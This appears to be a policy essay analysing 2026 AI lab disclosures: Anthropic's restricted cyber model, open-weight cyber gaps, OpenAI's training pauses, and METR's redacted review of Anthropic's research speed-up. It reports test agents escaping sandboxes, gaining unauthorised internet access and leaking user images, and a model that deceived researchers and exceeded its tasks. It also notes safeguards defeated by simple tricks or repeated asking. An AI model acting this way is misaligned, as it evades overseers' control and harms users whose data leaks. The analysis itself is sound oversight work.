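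This is the best evidence that the announcement sped up a rival. Anthropic had published a goal and a way to measure progress towards it, and Z.ai then trained for that skill and publicly compared itself with Anthropic. But Z.ai might have done so anyway. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, came out in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the company was already only about four months behind.

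Z.ai also copied some of Anthropic's caution. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and waited two weeks before publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary precautions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Nobody can take back published weights, so a two-week delay offers only brief protection.

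Customers remained interested despite the restricted access. According to Axios, large companies and governments around the world were clamouring in May for Mythos and similar models, to learn what they would soon face. Share prices of security companies are a poor guide to how investors understood the news, because a model that finds flaws cheaply can both compete with those companies and frighten their customers into spending more. By October, Anthropic had turned its emergency measure into a regular programme in which security teams could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI had made a similar change after GPT-2.

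Some governments responded defensively. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026) thought the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from criminals. A voluntary American review of new models also began that month.

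The other lesson was to build more, which Anthropic encouraged in its April announcement by calling the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government, cited Anthropic's 2025 hacking report and urged the country to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen would profit from such a programme and might have recommended it without Anthropic's evidence, but the hacking report gave it an example to use.

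### How much time the restriction bought

Restricting Mythos Preview could delay attackers only until they had a similar model, most likely an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined benchmarks and found a slightly longer gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest measurement, is the first to show an open-weight model matching a Mythos model.

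| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Barry, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
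| AISI, new simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Anthropic believes its head start ended with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for the company in September, says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the head start would have lasted slightly less than five months. But on Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 was only as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Adding the open-weight gap of six to seven months to April 7 gives an expected date for a comparable open model between early October and early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November. A head start of five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate.

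On the older trend, open models should have taken longer to reach Mythos Preview's level. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch's trend line, so closed models would normally have reached its level around November 2026, and open ones in May or June 2027. Even if it was only three months ahead, the low end of Epoch's range, open models would have reached that level no earlier than January 2027. This comparison is rough because AISI's simulated attacks and Epoch's benchmarks measure somewhat different things. Still, open developers seem to have matched the jump quickly. Perhaps they learned from Mythos Preview that it was possible, or perhaps the advances behind it were already spreading through the industry. According to AISI, the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same since July. If the warning had made open developers speed up more than Anthropic and OpenAI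 did, the gap should have narrowed.

The restriction probably provided less than five to seven months of real protection. A general release would have included safeguards that attackers had to defeat, and GPT-5.5 was on general sale anyway. However, GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, and their finding supports Anthropic's way of releasing models, much as LeCun had complained in 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a few tasks, AISI also got past its refusals easily, by asking again.

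Defenders used the time to look for vulnerabilities, and by Anthropic's count, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and the fix itself can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A project that finds thousands of flaws also leads to thousands of fixes that attackers can study, so some of its benefit depends on how quickly people update their software.

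Some publicity was useful. Anthropic could have given defenders the same access without a public announcement, but more than 50 organisations would have found it hard to keep the secret for months, and maintainers outside the project would not have known that they needed to hurry. But Anthropic could have told the public that a model had found serious flaws in widely used software, described the plan for fixing them, and left out the benchmark comparisons until it was ready to sell the model.

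### Whether an attack would have brought more restraint

Some critics argue that Anthropic's caution made the race worse. If the company had released Mythos Preview without realising what it could do, and hackers had then used it to break into a bank or a government, the shock might have led legislators to slow AI development. On this view, preventing such attacks lets companies carry on until their models can cause a much larger disaster. The argument has some force here because Anthropic, unlike a developer that releases open weights, could have withdrawn the model after an attack.

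It assumes that an attack would have been visible and that people would have blamed AI, but neither is certain. GPT-5.5 caused no obvious catastrophe after its release, and 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* suggests several reasons besides weak models. Safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to change their methods, and most break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic caught the hackers of 2025 because they used a product it could monitor. When it reported them, one US senator was alarmed, but many specialists argued about whether the company had exaggerated, and the federal government did not become more cautious that year.

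October 2026 was a better test. By then GLM-5.3 was available to anyone, and so many critical flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when the risks from AI models started to materialise. The workload strained security teams, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. The first response was to repair software rather than restrict AI. Bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models came about six weeks later. The attacks may have contributed to them, but so may an election and several other incidents.

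A serious attack could also have made the race faster. Booz Allen responded to a real espionage campaign by calling for more offensive AI, and the United States responded similarly to Sputnik. If a bank had been the victim and China the suspect, many officials would have wanted better cyberweapons before fewer AI models. The April warning led to government review of new models within two months, without any victims. That review was voluntary and easy to weaken, so a disaster might have produced something stronger. But an unannounced release would certainly have deprived defenders of their head start, while the political reaction might have brought either stronger review or a faster race.

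## OpenAI's 2026 safety incidents, training pauses and a shelved model

What happened at OpenAI in 2026 partly answers the question of whether an attack would lead to more restraint. In July, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the AI software company. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a launch. In 2019 it had only held back GPT-2, a model it had already trained, but in 2026 it also slowed its research.

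### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the problem on July 20. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI announced this pause only on August 18, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

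Anthropic had limited the danger from Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it, but that gives no protection against a model that does damage during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued after the July incident that a clever model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, which quoted him, also reported that some outside testers now had days instead of weeks to study new models as companies raced to release them.

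OpenAI was also worried about its next model, Astra, and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and put the model on sale as GPT-6 Astra within days, only a few weeks after the first pause ended.

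On September 20, another agent under test gained limited internet access without permission and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. Kahn saw the incident as a sign that August's security improvements had been insufficient. By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in others the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

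During the second pause, on September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) mentions honesty among the tests the model failed. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

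Gangwar also reported that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to work without human help much better than GPT-6. Jain said the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but such an agent may also bypass restrictions its developer imposed. This helps explain why the finding led to a delay. A company can sell a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands by choosing its customers carefully, but few customers want an agent that deceives the people it works for.

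On the day it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model.

### How much time OpenAI lost

The dates allow a rough estimate.

| What OpenAI delayed | Dates | Length |
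|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its next models | From late July | 14 days |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| Release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra | Planned for October, released around November 17 | 17 to 47 days |

The two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, or about a third. The September pause may also have held up GPT-6.2, so adding the pauses to the release delay would probably count some time twice. The delay for customers was two and a half to seven weeks. That could be too high if OpenAI had always planned GPT-6.2 for November, since customers would then have missed only an intermediate model, or too low if holding back the largest training run delays models OpenAI hasn't released yet.

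Monitoring could delay OpenAI's research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its research this way with a fixed supply of chips, the research would take about 20% longer, adding about ten weeks to a year's work. The real slowdown must be smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way and can buy more chips, but it would last as long as the monitoring did. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

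OpenAI has reasons to exaggerate how much its caution set it back. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". These statements make the company look responsible and support its case that rivals should accept similar limits.

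The pauses did little to interrupt sales. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week that it kept its most capable research models switched off. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. If OpenAI could use idle research chips to serve customers, the second pause would have set it back less than its length suggests, though there is no public evidence that it did so.

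### What rivals did in the meantime

At a staff meeting in early September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. NPR reported later that month that other industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would find it very difficult to reach agreement.

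OpenAI's pauses did not lead its competitors to stop releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro published the model's weights the same month. Both companies must have started work on these models well before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so the releases are not evidence that either one sped up to exploit the delay.

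The delay also did little lasting damage to OpenAI's position. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score until Fable 5.2 overtook it, and GPT-6.2 then roughly matched Fable 5.2. OpenAI was therefore ahead when it chose to wait. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a clear leader can take more safety precautions. A much harder test would be whether OpenAI shelves a model when it is clearly behind.

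OpenAI next tried to make its own restraint a rule for the whole industry. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki proposed the limits on November 22. He wanted to base them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, as scored before the later stages of its training. A lower score means better predictions. Laboratories would agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

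To make this proposal, OpenAI published a measure it had tracked privately since at least 2019, the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. A rival could treat the second number as a target, so even a proposal to slow down can include information that helps other labs advance faster.

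The risk is limited because OpenAI calculates the score on its own private code, so a rival can't tell what a score of 0.76 would correspond to on a different collection of code. But this also makes the score a poor basis for an agreement because, as Anthropic objected on December 4, the laboratories' scales are not comparable. No rival could check whether OpenAI was observing the limit, and The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside verifier. Laboratories could therefore still hide their internal capabilities, which is the obstacle to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

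### Whether the incidents were good advertising

A cynic could see the July disclosure as another advertisement, since models that can break into another company's systems are powerful. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could handle. On November 5 it launched a security product, GPT-6 Cyber, which it lists under both *Safety* news and products. OpenAI, which sells AI for cyber defense, used the July incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to argue both for stronger safety rules and for "putting advanced AI into defenders' hands".

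Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents, faced the same suspicion. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, headlined one article "Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies: Real worry or marketing?"

But much of what OpenAI admitted was bad advertising. News that the company's agents had leaked users' pictures was unlikely to attract customers, and the second escape made its August assurances look premature. Even the technical achievement helped a competitor, since Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to another Constellation Research headline.

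Demand for Astra shows that the incidents did not drive away enough customers to matter, but not that they attracted any. Customers were responding to a new and better model, and many would have wanted it even without the July incident. Sign-ups between the July disclosure and Astra's release would be better evidence, because OpenAI then had the bad publicity without the new product. OpenAI's marketing suggests that it saw loss of control as a problem for sales. It promoted GPT-6 Cyber as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents", offering buyers both a powerful model and reassurance about its behaviour.

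There is less evidence about investors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not intend to pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so its owners would bear them at first. The article predicts lower profit margins, but also a higher barrier for new companies building frontier models. Investors in an established laboratory might welcome that barrier. However, this forecast comes from a trade publication and is not evidence of what any investor decided.

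Staff seem to have taken the danger seriously. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of concerns its own researchers raised, and Siddiqui attributes the company's more cautious tone in September partly to resignations and to widely shared warnings from former researchers. People who leave are not typical of those who stay, but they know more than outsiders, and these researchers gave up well-paid jobs. If OpenAI had been using the incidents as publicity, losing researchers would have been a serious drawback.

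On balance, the incidents were poor advertising for OpenAI, though its products sold well anyway. They also differ from most of the warnings in earlier cases because OpenAI did not need to publish anything to act. It stopped its models in July because it knew what they had done. Publicity may have made the pauses longer or the rules stricter, but OpenAI would probably have exercised most of the same caution if the discovery had stayed secret, so little of that caution counts as warning value.

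OpenAI could hardly have kept the July incident secret, since the victim was another company. Outsiders were also looking for further cases, and in September the research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had accessed real organisations during tests. Neither company's motives are public, but OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their records or to speak up. If so, this would be one of its clearest benefits.

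### The polls and the White House accord

Americans were uneasy about AI that autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared the Quinnipiac poll with four others and found more negative than positive views in all five.

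Neither the AP-NORC nor the Quinnipiac result can be tied to a particular finding. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after July 20, and even then other news could explain a change. Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to escaped agents, such as its effect on jobs. The polls do show that the public was ready to believe OpenAI's disclosures, which would have made it easier for politicians to act.

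On September 29, the day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

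The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 came too late to have caused the White House meeting. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date, though it might have timed its announcement to look responsible in Washington. The July incident could have had more influence, because a requirement for safety teams and internal controls makes more sense as a response to models that cause trouble inside a laboratory than to hackers who misuse a finished product.

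However, officials had become cautious before July. On June 26, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to approve customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time because of security concerns. The Mythos disclosure explains this caution better than the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered more than three weeks later. The disclosure, the break-in and the approaching election probably all contributed to the accord, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each mattered.

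The July incident clearly prompted the House "kill switch" bill. OpenAI's new containment rules were also clearly a response to incidents, because the company named the ones that led to them. In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause a suspicious run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. By November, a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and frontier training ran without live internet access. These are real precautions, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

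## METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic: evidence removed to avoid helping rivals

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's new precautions came from OpenAI itself, but Anthropic allowed outsiders a closer look. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after eleven weeks of access to internal data. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

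### Why faster AI research is a dangerous capability

AI that speeds up AI research is indirectly dangerous, because it brings other dangerous abilities sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. Suppose again that safeguards will take 24 months to build and that dangerous systems are 26 months away. If capability research doubles its pace and safety research doesn't, the dangerous systems arrive after 13 months, 11 months before the safeguards. AI can help with safety research too, but faster research doesn't speed up some preparations, such as passing laws.

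Outsiders may also notice the acceleration late because, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Experts disagree about whether automating research will make progress accelerate or level off. CSET warns that new data may not settle this, since each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. It still thinks outsiders need better access to companies' internal indicators.

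Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this danger. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings on November 6 that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said the same in an amended filing on November 10.

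Publishing details about this ability is unusually risky because every AI company would like to know how a competitor doubled its pace, and rival developers are best placed to use that information.

### What METR examined

METR assigned about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff to the work from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

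Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the check would have helped to show whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities work.

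### About twice as fast

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the published estimates, all relative to the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
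| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines benchmarks. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, which makes further progress harder to measure.

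METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the index understated Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement by about a quarter, that alone would bring 1.9 down to 1.4. The speed-up would still be real, but much of it would come from a slow company catching up.

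The unreleased models suggest lasting acceleration. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models make this hard to maintain, and that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

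### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

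The 80% figure implies that AI alone multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.7, rather than doubling it. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 without AI, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. If the true speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, AI would multiply progress by only 1.2, and if it were 3, by 2.1.

Cotra explains that even the middle figure would require AI to help researchers a great deal. Capability grows partly through better algorithms and partly through more training compute. If each supplied half the old growth and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally,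 so research output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's estimate but does little to support it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in its own 2025 trial, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Cotra's estimate also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, which METR did not conclude.

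Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could soon change. In October 2026, AI was mostly helping people do research faster, which is far from building its own successors unaided.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

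The redactions removed most of what readers needed to check two of METR's conclusions. The first was that AI caused most of the speed-up. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for this judgement are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the second, that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because a process that keeps getting faster matters much more than a one-time doubling.

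METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers reason to wonder whether it held back.

Rivals still learned that Anthropic was moving fast, but most of them probably suspected this already. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's report mainly added confirmation from an organisation with less reason to exaggerate. The finding still surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

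### The two versions of the August risk report

METR had complained before about the evidence in Anthropic's regular reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability.

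METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products. Anthropic also said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

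Anthropic's public wording was literally true, and its belief that the estimate was probably too high gave it some basis for choosing that wording. But the difference matters because the company's own threshold was a factor of two. Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when the private report suggested it might already be above. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

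Concern about helping competitors doesn't easily explain this difference. Reading "roughly two" instead of "not yet two" would have shown legislators and the public that a safety threshold was close, but it wouldn't have helped a rival speed up its own research.

They also had to wait for the correction. The August report covered events only up to July 15, which Mowshowitz complained about at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review appeared 113 days after July 15. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, in that time it made as much progress as would previously have taken more than seven months.

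### Protecting the public or protecting the company

The risk that Anthropic cited is real. A competitor could learn from estimates of algorithmic progress which lines of research were working, and from an analysis of bottlenecks where to spend money. In Bostrom's terms, these are data hazards, which redaction can remove. Christiano argued in 2023 that published results did little to speed up developers because they already knew what their models could do. That argument is weaker here because a laboratory can't learn about another's internal research by using its products.

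Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. These two reasons are hard to separate, because a research method that would speed up a competitor is also a trade secret that Anthropic would want to hide even if it had no concern for safety.

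This gives a company a very broad excuse, because almost anything that reveals how quickly its research is moving, and why, could help a rival. If the company alone decides what to remove, it can also remove evidence that its safeguards are falling behind or that its forecasts are alarming. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic did this. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

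The redactions also left the headline finding public. Rivals could still learn that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and in the race models such news can make a close competitor take less care. Investors could learn it too and may have found it attractive. Anthropic therefore prevented other laboratories from copying its methods but gave them more reason to hurry. Hiding the headline as well might have reduced that pressure, but it would have left the public with no independent warning.

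Secrecy also makes a slowdown harder to arrange. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Rivals would want proof that Anthropic had slowed too, and the measurements they would need might be among those the company considers too dangerous to publish.

### Other ways to publish the finding

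Anthropic and METR could have chosen other ways of balancing these risks. The table compares what each audience would learn.

| Method | Public, legislators and investors | Rivals | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions without evidence | That research has sped up, on the evaluator's word | That a competitor is moving fast, but not how | No more than the public |
| All the evidence, after a delay | The full case, perhaps too late to act on | Methods that may be out of date | No more than the public, unless they get it early |
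| Evidence to regulators only | Whatever officials choose to announce | Nothing, unless it leaks | Enough to check the company's claims |
| Aggregated data | The size of the trend, but not its causes | Roughly how fast a competitor is moving | No more than the public |

Delaying publication works better for evidence than for conclusions. Open-weight developers have recently matched leading models' cyber abilities within four to seven months, so keeping a research method secret might lose much of its value in about that time. But at twice the old pace, AI advances as much in six months as it used to in a year. Anthropic could have let METR publish its conclusions in November and promised to release most of the missing evidence the following spring.

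Disclosure to regulators would help rivals least. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could compare what several companies told them and force a company to explain inconsistencies. But they might also use the information to race. The commission that advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI might not have seen METR's evidence as a reason to slow down.

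METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about monitoring and the pace of progress. METR prepared private reports before publishing. If evaluators collected the same measures from all four companies, they could publish an average that showed how fast the industry was moving without revealing who was ahead.

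Aggregated data can be informative without containing any instructions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure alone that coding agents had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. But because he could publish the whole calculation, they could say exactly where they thought it went wrong, which outsiders cannot do with METR's 80% figure.

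Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures for the whole industry: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic published its current figures for all three and plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. That access would help with the biggest weakness of aggregated data, which is that the company chooses and calculates the numbers. The access would help much less if Anthropic could still redact what the evaluators found.

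A combination would probably work best. The public would get the conclusions and aggregated measures immediately, regulators and more than one evaluator would see the evidence, and Anthropic would publish the rest once it was old. Someone without a stake in the company should decide which details are too dangerous to release. Rivals would learn little more than they did in November, and readers would no longer have to trust a single evaluator.

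### Forecasters respond

Journalists and forecasters reacted within days. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and Mowshowitz wrote that it had moved many people towards shorter timelines.

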